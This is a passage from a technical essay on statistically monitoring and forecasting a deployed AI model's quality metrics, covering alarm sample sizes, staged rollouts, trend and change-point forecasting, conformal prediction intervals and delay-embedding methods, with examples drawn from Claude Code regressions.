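Slicing saves fewer sessions as the number of slices grows. If the operator tests ten slices and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, each slice has to meet a 0.5% standard, which raises the sessions needed from 48 to 81. That is still a large saving, but five languages, four kinds of task, three models and two lengths of idle time make 120 combinations, and 1,000 scored sessions a day would leave about eight for each. The operator also has to think of the right slice, and idle time is an obvious choice only to someone who has read the postmortem.

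Monitoring several metrics can catch a fault that one metric would miss, but it also increases the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent metrics, each tested once at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Correcting for this raises the sample needed to detect a 3-point fall from about 2,150 tasks to 3,660. It seems better to set alarms on two or three metrics and record the rest for diagnosis.

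The metrics should also fail in different ways. A pass rate on fixed tasks, a sliced success rate on live traffic and a judge's gap on anchors are useful together because each responds differently to a change in the users, the system or the judge. Three pass rates on similar coding benchmarks would add much less information.

In a staged rollout, the operator first gives an update to a random share of users and compares them with everyone else over the same days. Both groups have the same mix of users, the same judge and the same busy servers, so these factors largely cancel out. With an even split, detecting a 3-point fall takes about 4,320 scored sessions in each group, or just under nine days at 1,000 scored sessions a day. Giving the update to only 5% of users exposes fewer people to a bad update, but detecting the fall then takes five times as long, because the operator needs about 2,270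 scored sessions from that group and collecting them takes 45 days.

Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts, soak periods (waits before wider release that give slow faults time to appear) and a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. An operator that rents a model through an API can stage its own changes this way, but it can't stage the provider's silent updates, which usually reach all of the operator's users at once. For those updates, it can only compare new readings with past ones.

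## Forecasting a slow trend and the problem of sudden breaks

When a metric fell last month, past readings can help an operator forecast its value a month from now if the change is slow and continues, but they are almost no help in predicting a change that the provider will make on a date it chooses.

### What the past can predict

A simple model splits the reading on day $t$ into five parts:

$$y_t = \ell + b\,t + s_t + J_t + e_t.$$

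Here $\ell$ is the level, $b$ the trend per day, $s_t$ the seasonal pattern, $J_t$ the sum of all sudden steps so far, and $e_t$ the noise.

| Part | Example | Can past readings predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Level | A pass rate of about 56% | Yes, until a step moves it |
| Slow trend | Users' questions get slightly harder every week | Yes, if it continues and is large compared with the noise |
| Seasonal pattern | More failures on weekdays, when servers are busy | Yes, after several complete cycles |
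| Steps | A new system prompt | Not the next one |
| Noise | Lucky and unlucky runs | No, apart from some carry-over between neighbouring days |

Mistaking a step for a trend makes the forecast wrong. Suppose a pass rate drops by 6 points halfway through a 60-day series and then stays at the new level. A straight line fitted to all 60 days falls by 0.15 points a day. Thirty days after the series ends, the line is 12 points below the original level, twice the real drop. The operator should therefore run a change detector first and fit the trend only to readings taken after the last step.

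Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026), in *Black-Mamba*, similarly divide each change due to drift into a part that follows from the history and noise that averages zero. They argue that forecasting is worthwhile only if the predictable part adds up to more than the noise over the period that matters. In their experiments, a forecasting model that kept adapting to its recent errors did much better than a frozen copy on artificial series with built-in drift, but hardly any better on real benchmark series. Their diagnostics found material drift in only two of the real datasets.

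### The standard forecasts

The simplest forecast for $h$ days ahead repeats the last value:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = y_t.$$

The latest reading is the best forecast for a random walk, a series in which each reading equals the previous one plus an independent random step. The steps accumulate, so the standard deviation of the error $h$ steps ahead grows in proportion to $\sqrt{h}$.

Exponential smoothing averages all past readings but gives recent ones more weight. It updates a level every day and uses that level as the forecast for every horizon:

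$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad \hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a level of 56% and a new reading of 46% give a new level of 55%.

Autoregression uses the autocorrelation of the series. In its simplest form, the forecast returns to the long-run average $\mu$ at a rate set by the correlation $\phi$ between neighbouring days:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \mu + \phi^h (y_t - \mu).$$

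If $\phi = 0.3$ and today's reading is 10 points below average, the forecast is 3 points below average for tomorrow and 0.9 for the day after. Within a week, today's reading makes almost no difference to the forecast.

The local linear trend model keeps both a level and a slope, and corrects them every day by a fraction of that day's forecast error $\varepsilon_t$:

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + \alpha\varepsilon_t, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + \beta\varepsilon_t, \qquad \hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t + h\,b_t.$$

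A straight line is the special case in which the slope never changes.

The table gives the distance, in percentage points, from the forecast to either edge of a 95% band for a single reading. The figures assume that each model is correct and that its daily errors have a standard deviation of 7 points. Only the figures for the straight line include the error in estimating the model.

| Forecast | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
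|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression ($\phi = 0.3$) | 13.7 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Exponential smoothing ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 13.7 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 18.9 |
| Straight line through 60 days | 14.2 | 14.3 | 15.1 | 18.5 |
| Local linear trend ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.01$) | 13.7 | 14.5 | 24 | 80 |
| Last value | 13.7 | 36 | 75 | 130 |

The models give similar forecasts for tomorrow but very different ones for next quarter. Autoregression has the narrowest band at 90 days because it assumes a fixed average, which an operator worried about drift can't assume. The local linear trend allows the slope to change, and the effect of a small error in the slope grows with every day of the forecast. At 90 days its band is 80 points either way, which is wider than the whole scale from 0% to 100%. Repeating the last value, the forecast for a random walk, gives an even wider band. A percentage can't vary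 that much, so a pass rate with this much daily noise can't follow a random walk for long.

### Sixty days of noisy readings

The coding assistant with 50 tasks a day has daily noise of 7 points. With $n = 60$ days of data, the standard error of the fitted slope is

$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum (t-\bar t)^2}} = \frac{7}{\sqrt{17{,}995}} \approx 0.05 \text{ points a day},$$

where $\bar t$ is the middle of the period. A true fall of 3 points over the 60 days is also 0.05 points a day, only one standard error from zero. A test at the 5% level would detect it about one time in six. About equally often, the fitted line would slope upwards.

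The forecast has two bands, one for the underlying pass rate and one for an individual reading. Thirty days ahead is 59.5 days from the middle of the data, so the standard error of the underlying rate is

$$7\sqrt{\frac{1}{60} + \frac{59.5^2}{17{,}995}} \approx 3.2.$$

That gives a 95% band of about 6 points either way. For a single reading, the band widens to about 15 points either way, because the day's own noise adds 1 under the square root. If the line has reached 53% and falls by 0.05 points a day, the forecast for day 90 is 51.5%. The band for the underlying rate then runs from 45% to 58%, which includes the original 56%, and the band for a single reading runs from 36% to 67%.

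Waiting improves a slope estimate faster than it improves an average, because the slope's standard error after $n$ days is proportional to $1/n^{3/2}$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$. After 123 days the operator would have an 80% chance of detecting the trend, but by then the pass rate would have fallen by 6 points. Running 500 independent tasks a day would give a similar chance within the original 60 days. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error after 60 days rises from 0.05 to 0.07, so detecting the trend would take longer or require more tasks a day.

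### How frozen models age

The best-known evidence that models decline slowly comes from a study by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They applied four standard kinds of model, from a regression to a small neural network, to each of 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training the model on one year of data and testing it days or months later. They reported degradation in 91% of the pairs.

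That figure covers several patterns, and only some were smooth enough to forecast. Trend forecasting suits the gradual pattern because the error grew no faster than a straight line. Some errors also rose and fell over a year, even when the original data had no seasonal pattern, and an operator could predict that cycle after seeing it more than once.

One neural network showed the "explosive" pattern. It was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated quickly, while a regression trained on the same data stayed accurate. A line fitted to the network's good year would have forecast another good year. In other cases, the typical error stayed low while the spread of errors grew, so a metric that tracked only the average would have missed the change. Some models' errors clustered around a few values and switched between them, which a straight line cannot describe.

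Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes, so even these results come from conditions that favour forecasting. They also kept their models frozen as the world changed. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is live traffic, where users' questions change and the model's knowledge goes out of date. If the prompts and answer key are fixed, a frozen language model's score should not decline gradually, and most changes in the metric will probably be sudden steps.

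### Why readings give no notice of an update

Suppose a provider will replace a model tonight. Until then, the old weights, prompt and servers produce the readings, just as they would if the provider had no such plan. Any series of readings is therefore equally probable in both cases, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{update}\mid\text{readings})}{P(\text{no update}\mid\text{readings})} = \frac{P(\text{update})}{P(\text{no update})} \times 1.$$

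The metric's readings don't change the odds of an update. More data or a better forecasting model wouldn't help, because the cause of an update lies outside the system that the metric measures. No one could have predicted from February's pass rates that Anthropic would lower Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March 2026.

The argument fails if the metric, or something related to it, influences the provider. Anthropic reversed the change to reasoning effort after complaints, so a visible drop in quality may make a correction more likely. The argument also fails if the provider has already given the update to a small share of users, because live traffic then contains a trace of it. An observer can use that trace to detect that a change has begun, but not to predict when the provider will extend the update to everyone.

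### Putting a probability on the next change

The operator can still estimate how likely a change is from how often changes have happened. If they occur independently at a constant average rate $\lambda$ (a Poisson process), the probability of at least one within a time $T$ is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}.$$

The "deepseek-chat" identifier went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, or 0.53 a month. The probability of at least one release in the next month is then $1 - e^{-0.53} \approx 41\%$. With only ten events, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.25 to 0.97 a month, which gives a range of 22% to 62% for the probability.

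The rate has to be estimated for the provider in question. Log-probability tracking found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, which implies only a 7% chance of a change in 30 days. An operator whose own endpoint has shown no change for six months still can't assume a rate of zero. At 95% confidence, that record is compatible with a rate as high as 0.5 changes a month, which would mean a 39% chance of a change in the next month.

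In a Poisson process, no change is "overdue", because the probability of a change next month is the same after a quiet year as after a busy week. Real changes, however, often come in bursts. The three faults in Claude Code began within about six weeks of each other, and each led to a correction. It therefore seems sensible to raise the estimated probability of another change for a while after any change.

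The forecast band should also account for these probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that each release moves the true pass rate up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. At 0.53 releases a month, these shifts add $0.53 \times 5^2 \approx 13$ to the variance of the 30-day forecast. The band for the underlying rate widens from about 6 points either way to 9.5. The band for a single reading grows only from 15 to 17, because most of its width comes from daily noise.

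Operators can use a release schedule to find the dates of some possible breaks that they can't predict from the metric. Providers often announce when they will retire an old version, and operators know when they plan to edit their own system prompts. An operator who knows the date can collect a large batch of results just before the change and another just after. The schedule doesn't show how large the change will be or in which direction, and it doesn't include silent updates.

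### Pretrained forecasting models

Since about 2023, researchers have trained large neural networks on billions or trillions of data points from many kinds of time series. These networks can forecast a new series without being fitted to it. The best-known families are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM, Salesforce's Moirai, and Toto from the monitoring company Datadog. Tests usually compare them with the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last day or week.

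Pretrained models did poorly in early tests on operational data. Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, tested six of them on requests to Huawei's cloud service, forecasting from two and a half to 28 hours ahead. The seasonal naive forecast beat all six on every dataset and at every horizon, often with half the error of TimesFM. The best of the six did well because it had in effect learned to copy the previous day. The strong daily cycles in the data favoured copying, and some of the models tested were the smallest in their families.

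Three months later, Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025), in *This Time is Different*, reported the opposite on a much larger collection. Their benchmark, BOOM, contains 2,807 groups of series such as error rates, latency and memory use. These are the average errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast, so lower is better:

| Forecast | Relative error on BOOM |
|---|---|
| Toto | 0.617 |
| Moirai | 0.710 |
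| TimesFM 2.0 | 0.725 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.726 |
| Automatically fitted autoregressive model (Auto-ARIMA) | 0.824 |
| Automatically fitted exponential smoothing (Auto-ETS) | 0.842 |

Toto's lead deserves some caution, because Datadog built both the model and the benchmark from its own systems, although it kept the training and test environments separate. Moirai, TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt had no such advantage and still had errors 12% to 14% lower than Auto-ARIMA's. Two other pretrained models in the test, Time-MoE and VisionTS, did worse than Auto-ARIMA.

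The seasonal naive forecast is easy to beat on a noisy metric. If the assistant's true pass rate stays at 56%, the naive forecast repeats an old reading, including its noise, so its typical error is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a forecast that always gives 56%. The plain average would therefore score $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ without predicting any change. The average or exponential smoothing is a better baseline for judging a pretrained model.

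Public benchmarks can also overstate how well these models forecast. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) points out that the main benchmarks use data that was public before the models were trained, and *It's TIME* (2026) adds that leaks are harder to spot in numbers than in text. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. It tracks activity in 400 GitHub projects, where releases and new tools cause frequent shifts. In a snapshot up to 12 February 2026, the four pretrained models took the top four places, ahead of the seasonal naive forecast and five statistical methods. The daily forecasts had been running for less than six weeks by then, so the ranking may change.

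Even the newest models are weak at forecasting slow trends. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, made the linear trend in real series steeper and measured how closely each forecast followed it. A straight line followed the trend best in every test set, and seven pretrained models, including TimesFM 3.0, Chronos-2 and Toto 2.0, had much larger errors. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, found that Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto pull their forecasts back towards the historical average.

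The straight line had an advantage in the first of these tests because the change was linear. Forecasting less than the full trend can also be right. A slope only one standard error from zero, like the assistant's, is more likely than a steep trend to be noise, and a forecast that extends it in full will usually do worse. Zhang and colleagues found that training Chronos-2 only to follow such changes raised its forecast error by 12%. Pulling back reduces accuracy when the trend is real and the horizon is long. In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) claim first place on three benchmarks but still list the gap to classical methods at long horizons as a problem to solve.

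No pretrained model can predict what isn't in the data. In results on simple tasks, Ghoroghchian and colleagues report that Chronos-2's error on a random walk was 1.02 times that of repeating the last value, which is about as good as any method can do. More troubling, the ratio improved only to 0.98 when they added a second series that revealed the future of the first exactly. An operator who knows a release date should therefore be wary of passing it to such a model as an extra input, though the test used a different kind of input from a calendar. It is safer to add an explicit step change at that date to a simple model.

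None of these evaluations used a language model's pass rate or refusal rate. Sixty daily readings with 7 points of noise contain little information that a pretrained forecasting model could use but exponential smoothing would miss.

### Prediction intervals after a break

The bands so far depend on a model of the noise. Conformal prediction avoids this by using the forecast's own past errors. In the basic version, called split conformal prediction, the operator collects the absolute errors of past forecasts and finds the size that 90% of them did not exceed. The forecast plus or minus that amount is the 90% interval. The guarantee of 90% coverage requires the past and future data to be exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) explains that data are exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally probable. A break violates this condition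 because the errors after it differ from those before it.

For the coding assistant, the 90% interval extends 11.5 points either side of 56%. If an update lowers the true pass rate by 10 points and the forecast stays at 56%, the interval contains only 58% of the new readings. After a 3-point fall, the interval still contains 87% of them, so an operator who watched only the coverage would hardly notice the change.

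A real case was worse. On 1 October 2021, a date announced in advance, Australia's electricity market changed how it settled prices. In *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, Karl Li (2026) found that a 90% interval fixed before the change covered 51.5% of the next 400 days.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the half-width $q$ after every reading:

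$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \gamma\,(\text{miss}_t - 0.1).$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the reading fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the interval's width changes. With $\gamma = 1$, a miss widens the interval by 0.9 points on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.1, so the width settles when one reading in ten misses. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), this method kept its coverage near 90% on simulated series after the forecasting model developed a new systematic error, while the coverage of split conformal prediction fell to about 84%.

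After the assistant's 10-point fall, however, the adaptive interval needs about 25 days to get back to 80% coverage. It gets there by widening around the wrong centre, but moving the forecast to 46% would be better. The method controls the share of misses over a long period, which gives little assurance about the next interval. An interval that is too wide one month and too narrow the next can still miss exactly 10% of the time overall.

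If the date of the break is known, the operator can discard the old errors and start again. The standard method needs at least nine new errors to give a finite 90% interval, so at one reading a day the operator waits nine days for one. Li simulated a very large break and measured how far the next interval's coverage was from 90%. Fifty forecasts after the break, the gap averaged 3.5 percentage points with a restart and 5.2 with the best method that did not use the date. When no break occurred, restarting made the gap larger, at 3.6 points compared with 1.7.

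Real breaks gave less reason to restart the adaptive method. Li examined nine announced changes in power markets and at a central bank, and only the Australian one was large enough for a gain from restarting to be detectable. Even there, 50 days after the change, the next interval's coverage was at least 45 percentage points away from 90% with every method tested, presumably because the errors kept changing after the announced date.

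## Reconstructing hidden dynamics from one series

The forecasting methods described so far extend a level, a slope or a correlation, and treat everything else as noise. But some series that look irregular also contain predictable structure. If a fixed rule drives the system, it has probably been in nearly its present state before, and what followed then is a good guide to what will follow now. Those earlier states are hard to recognise from one metric, so delay embedding looks for them by comparing runs of successive readings.

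### Why two readings beat one

A hypothetical chatbot's average response time swings between about 4 and 6 seconds. A queue builds up, the serving software adds machines, the queue drains, the software removes the machines, and the queue builds up again. The cycle takes six minutes, and the operator records the response time every minute.

A reading of 5.0 seconds occurs twice per cycle, once as the response time rises and once as it falls, so the next reading could be about 5.9 or about 4.1. We can tell which to expect from the previous reading, because the response time is rising if that reading was 4.1 and falling if it was 5.9.

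Two response times can stand in for the queue length and the number of machines, which the operator never measured, because these hidden variables affect each other and the metric. Garland and Bradley (2013) describe the same mechanism inside a computer in *On the importance of nonlinear modeling in computer performance prediction*. A processor can't calculate until its data arrive from memory, so a change in one hidden variable spreads to the others and affects whatever somebody measures.

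### What Takens proved

In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved that this works in general, under strict conditions. Suppose the state has dimension $d$, and the operator forms a vector of $m$ readings spaced $\tau$ apart:

$$\mathbf{x}_t = (x_t,\; x_{t-\tau},\; x_{t-2\tau},\; \ldots,\; x_{t-(m-1)\tau}).$$

As the system moves through its states, these vectors trace out a faithful copy of its path, provided that:

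- a fixed, smooth, deterministic rule moves the state within a bounded smooth surface, without outside influence (mathematicians call such a system autonomous);
- the reading is a smooth, noise-free function of the state, and a generic one, meaning that it isn't one of the rare functions that hide part of the state;
- $m$ is at least $2d+1$;
- $\tau$ is not a multiple of the period of any cycle in the system. For the chatbot, a delay of six minutes would pair every reading with an identical one.

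The number $2d+1$ comes from the requirement that two different states never produce the same vector. Two curves in a plane often cross, and nudging one only moves the crossing. In three dimensions, a slight nudge separates them. More generally, two $d$-dimensional surfaces in an $m$-dimensional space typically meet in a set of dimension $2d-m$, and if $m$ exceeds $2d$, they typically don't meet at all.

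Tim Sauer, James Yorke and Martin Casdagli relaxed the requirement in 1991, so that $m$ only has to exceed twice the dimension of the set of states the system actually visits. The chatbot's cycle is a closed curve, which has dimension one, so three readings are enough however many variables produce it. Two happened to be enough because the loop they trace in the plane doesn't cross itself. The Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, requires seven readings under Takens' condition and five under the relaxed one, though three are enough in practice.

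The copy matches the original path up to a smooth change of coordinates, as if the path were drawn on a rubber sheet and the sheet were stretched without tearing. It preserves cycles, steady states and Lyapunov exponents (the rates at which nearby states move apart). Distances and angles change, and the coordinates no longer correspond to particular quantities in the system. An operator who reconstructs the chatbot's loop can't read the length of the queue from it, or even tell that there is a queue.

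Garland (2018) points out in the doctoral thesis *Prediction in Projection* that the past state nearest to the present one can be different in the copy than in the original system. Forecasts from neighbours depend on which states are nearest. The theorem also assumes an infinitely long series without noise, so even careful choices of $\tau$ and $m$ cannot guarantee that a reconstruction from real data is correct.

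### From past neighbours to a forecast

Since the theorem leaves $\tau$ almost free, the usual way to choose it is a rule of thumb that Andrew Fraser and Harry Swinney proposed in 1986. The operator sorts the readings into bins and computes the mutual information between each reading and the one $\tau$ steps earlier:

$$I(\tau) = \sum_{a,b} p_\tau(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p_\tau(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of readings in bin $a$, and $p_\tau(a,b)$ is the share of pairs with the later reading in bin $a$ and the earlier one in bin $b$. Mutual information is zero when the two readings are independent. The readings are nearly identical at a very short delay and unrelated at a very long one, so Fraser and Swinney recommended the first minimum of $I(\tau)$ as a compromise. Some series have no minimum. Garland's example is a first-order autoregression, the simple model of correlated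 daily noise from the earlier sections.

The standard way to choose $m$ is to count false nearest neighbours, which are vectors that are close only because they contain too few readings. The operator finds each vector's nearest neighbour and adds one more past reading to both. If the added readings differ by more than about ten times the original distance, the neighbour is false. The operator increases $m$ until fewer than about 10% of neighbours are false.

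Once both numbers are chosen, the method finds the past vectors closest to the present one, looks up the reading that followed each, and averages those readings to produce the forecast. To forecast further ahead, it appends each forecast to the series and repeats these steps.

Here are 19 readings of the chatbot's response time, in seconds:

5.0, 5.9, 5.8, 5.1, 4.1, 4.2, 4.9, 5.8, 5.9, 4.9, 4.2, 4.1, 5.1, 6.0, 5.8, 5.0, 4.2, 4.1, 5.0.

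That is too few to estimate mutual information, so we take $\tau = 1$. With single readings ($m = 1$), six earlier values lie within 0.1 of the latest one. The readings that followed those six average 5.0, although none of them was near 5.0. Minute 10, with a reading of 4.9, is a false neighbour because the reading before it was 5.9, while the reading before the latest one was 4.1. That difference of 1.8 is eighteen times the distance between the minute 10 reading and the latest one.

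With $m = 2$ the present vector is (5.0, 4.1). These are its two nearest neighbours and, for comparison, two vectors further away:

| Minute | Reading | Previous reading | Distance | Next reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 0.10 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.14 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.80 | 4.9 |
| 16 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 1.70 | 4.2 |

Averaging what followed the first two gives a forecast of 5.9 seconds.

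A much simpler rule, an autoregression with two terms, does equally well here. For a smooth six-step cycle around 5.0, the next reading is the latest one minus the one before it, plus 5.0, which also gives 5.9. Forecasting from neighbours is worth the extra work only when no single linear rule fits the whole series, for example when response times rise slowly and then fall sharply once the new machines start.

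The method can work well when there is no such rule. *Prediction in Projection* (Garland and Bradley, 2015) lists successful forecasts of measles and chickenpox outbreaks and of marine plankton. In the paper's own test on a laser's fluctuating output, the method's error in predicting the next reading was about an eighth of the error from repeating the last value.

### Simplex projection and the S-map

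George Sugihara and Robert May published the best-known version, simplex projection, in 1990. It uses $m+1$ neighbours, the smallest number of points that can enclose another point in $m$ dimensions (a triangle in a plane). Closer neighbours get more weight. If $d_i$ is the distance to neighbour $i$ and $d_1$ the distance to the nearest, the weight is

$$w_i = e^{-d_i/d_1}.$$

In the example, the three nearest neighbours have weights of 0.368, 0.243 and 0.0003, and the forecast is 5.92. The third neighbour was in a different part of the cycle and barely affects the forecast.

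Sugihara and May also used the forecasts to distinguish chaos from measurement noise. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so forecasts are accurate one step ahead and get steadily worse at longer horizons. If the series is a regular cycle with independent measurement noise, forecasts are about equally accurate at every horizon. Correlated noise makes this test unreliable, because forecasts of it also get worse at longer horizons.

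The S-map, which Sugihara introduced in 1994, fits a linear regression for each forecast and gives past vectors that resemble the present one more weight:

$$w_i = e^{-\theta d_i/\bar d},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance. At $\theta = 0$ every past vector counts equally and the S-map is an ordinary autoregression. As $\theta$ rises, the regression depends more and more on similar states. The operator tries several values and compares the errors on held-out readings. If the error is lowest at $\theta = 0$, the linear model is all that the data support. A clear improvement at higher values suggests that the rule changes with the state.

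### Is there a rule to find?

These procedures produce a forecast from any series, including pure noise. The basic test for false neighbours doesn't protect against this, since it can classify random numbers as a system with few dimensions. In 1992 James Theiler and colleagues proposed a better safeguard, surrogate data.

The operator first states a simple explanation, usually that the series is linear, stationary noise with some autocorrelation, and then generates artificial series, called surrogates, that fit this explanation but otherwise resemble the real one. The standard method splits the series into waves of different frequencies (a Fourier transform), shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again. The shifts preserve the autocorrelation and destroy any other pattern. The operator then forecasts the real series and 19 surrogates in the same way. If the simple explanation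 were true, the real series would have the smallest error of the 20 only one time in twenty.

Passing this test rules out one kind of noise but doesn't show that the series follows a deterministic rule. A silent update halfway through the series can also produce a pass, because the surrogates don't contain the step it causes. The operator should therefore remove known steps before running the test. The test can also miss a deterministic pattern. The chatbot's cycle is almost perfectly regular, but shifting a single wave gives another single wave, so the surrogates would be as easy to forecast as the original.

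Permutation entropy is a quicker check, and it needs no forecasting model. It counts how often each ordering of $\ell$ successive readings occurs. The chatbot's first three readings, for instance, run lowest, highest, middle. If $p(\pi)$ is the share of ordering $\pi$, the entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 \ell!}\sum_\pi p(\pi)\,\log_2 p(\pi).$$

Normalized permutation entropy is 1 for independent noise, which produces all orderings equally often, and 0 for a steadily rising series. A common guideline is to collect enough data for about 100 occurrences per possible ordering. Four readings have 24 possible orderings, so this takes about 2,400 readings, or more than six years of a daily metric.

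### Forecasting a running computer

Garland, Bradley and their colleagues tried delay embedding on software. They measured how many instructions a processor completed per clock cycle, taking a reading every 100,000 instructions while a program ran. A computer suits the method unusually well because its wiring and the contents of its memory determine what it does next.

In *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability*, Garland, James and Bradley (2014) recorded three programs 15 times each and split each recording of one program into six phases, which gave 120 series of eight kinds. They used the first 90% of each series to forecast the rest, one reading at a time. An error of 1 in the table equals the average error, over that first 90%, of predicting that each reading will repeat the previous one.

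| Program | Nearest neighbour | Fitted linear model (ARIMA) | Average so far | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| col_major, a short loop that fills a matrix | 0.050 | 0.599 | 0.571 | 1.001 |
| dgesdd, matrix algebra, fifth phase | 0.718 | 2.370 | 20.870 | 1.001 |
| dgesdd, second phase | 1.279 | 2.163 | 3.054 | 1.125 |
| 403.gcc, a compiler | 1.530 | 1.837 | 1.797 | 1.138 |

The nearest-neighbour forecast was best on five of the eight kinds. Its most impressive result was on col_major, where it achieved a twentyfold improvement over repeating the last value. As Garland and colleagues acknowledge, that baseline is weak because the metric jumps up and down at almost every reading. The improvement over the plain average is still about elevenfold.

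On the compiler, the neighbour method did worse than repeating the last value. Garland's thesis gives the average-so-far forecast an error of 0.951 on this program, while the earlier paper gives 1.797, so it is unclear which simple baseline is best, but one of them beats the neighbour method either way. Choosing the delay with hindsight reduced the neighbour method's error from 1.530 to 1.239, which is still worse than the best baseline. Permutation entropy, weighted towards large movements, was 0.51 for col_major and 0.94 for the compiler. The compiler is as deterministic as the col_major loop, but its readings reveal too little of the underlying rule for the method to forecast well.

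The 2013 comparison used a stronger baseline, a linear regression that also used three other measurements, such as the number of times the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. With only the one series, the neighbour method had smaller errors on three of four programs. The exception was a speech recogniser, 482.sphinx, where its error was 13.7% of the range of readings and the regression's was 11.6%. When Garland and Bradley took readings a tenth as often, the neighbour method had the smallest error in their table on all four programs. Its lead on the compiler was negligible, with an error of 19.6% against 19.9% for predicting the average.

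How far ahead the method could forecast depended on the program. Garland, James and Bradley (2013), in *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, forecast 4,000 readings at once. The error was 1.6% of the range for col_major and 7.8% for a similar loop, but 20% for the compiler and 37% for the speech recogniser. In the comparison with regression, predicting the average gave errors of about 14% and 25% on those last two programs. The long forecasts of the complex programs were therefore probably worse than predicting the average, although the two studies may have used different stretches of data. The loops and the complex programs also ran on different machines, so software was not the only difference between them.

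4,000 readings cover only about a tenth of a second, assuming one instruction per cycle on the faster of the two machines.

Garland's thesis also tests forecasts of 10, 50 and 100 readings. They comfortably beat repeating the last value on col_major, and the 10-reading forecasts beat it even on the compiler. But the thesis no longer compares forecasts with the average or the linear model at these longer horizons. The last value becomes a poor forecast as the horizon grows, so beating it doesn't show that the neighbours improve on an average.

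### A deployed AI metric against the conditions

Takens' theorem applies only to a system whose present state affects its next one. A frozen language model tested daily on a fixed prompt set has no such dynamics, because each test starts from the same weights and prompts and leaves both unchanged. Past readings therefore help predict tomorrow's only by showing the metric's average level, and adding more delays won't improve the forecast. Any dynamics must come from what surrounds the model: queues and caches, stored memories of earlier conversations, retraining on recent traffic, or users who change their habits in response to the answers.

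Suppose the coding assistant's true pass rate follows a hidden six-day cycle, rising and falling 5 points around its average. At the midpoint of the cycle, the rising and falling phases differ by 8.7 points in the previous day's true rate. With 50 tasks a day, the noise has a standard deviation of 7 points, so even two visits to exactly the same state produce pairs of readings that are typically 14 points apart, and the operator would be choosing neighbours largely by luck. Reducing that distance to 2 points would take about 2,460 independent tasks a day. Longer vectors bring in more noise, because every noisy reading appears in $m$ of them.

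If the dynamics are chaotic, noise also limits the forecast horizon. An error grows roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent and $1/\lambda$ is the Lyapunov time. In *Model adaptive phase space reconstruction*, Dhadphale, Kraemer and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to choose the delays that minimise the forecast error. On the Lorenz system, its forecasts stayed accurate for seven to eight Lyapunov times. An error grows between 1,100-fold and 3,000-fold over that time, so the initial error must be tiny. If the readings span 20 points, an initial error of 7 grows to the full span in about one Lyapunov time. On measurements from a turbulent combustion chamber in its chaotic regime, the new method performed at best midway between two older methods.

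Outside interventions violate the requirement that the system follow a fixed rule. After an update, neighbours from before the update show what the old system would have done next. The computer experiments avoided this problem because Garland kept other processes on the machine to a minimum and recorded only while the target program was running. For the program that changed its behaviour partway, the researchers marked the phases by eye afterwards, which an operator making forecasts can't do. Jaroslav Stark and colleagues extended Takens' theorem to systems under outside influence, but the reconstruction then depends on the influence, so an operator would need to know what the provider did and when, and have past examples of similar interventions.

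If the user base keeps growing or shifts towards new topics, the system never returns to an earlier state, so the past contains no close neighbours of the current one. A weekly rhythm in usage is harmless because the time of the week becomes part of the state. Computing the metric on a fixed prompt set removes the effect of changing users, but it also removes most of the dynamics to be reconstructed.

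The metric must also respond to the hidden variable. The Claude Code bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning affected only sessions left idle for over an hour. A benchmark that never leaves a session idle that long gives the same readings with or without the bug, so the operator can't recover that part of the state from it, however many delays they use. A pass rate that stays at 100% while the system changes also gives no information about the change.

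Reconstruction also needs many readings, and the number required rises steeply with the dimension of the dynamics. One phase of the matrix program supplied about 21,000 readings, which would take 57 years to collect at one a day. If new versions of a model came as often as the "deepseek-chat" releases, a daily metric would yield only about 58 readings before the rule might change.

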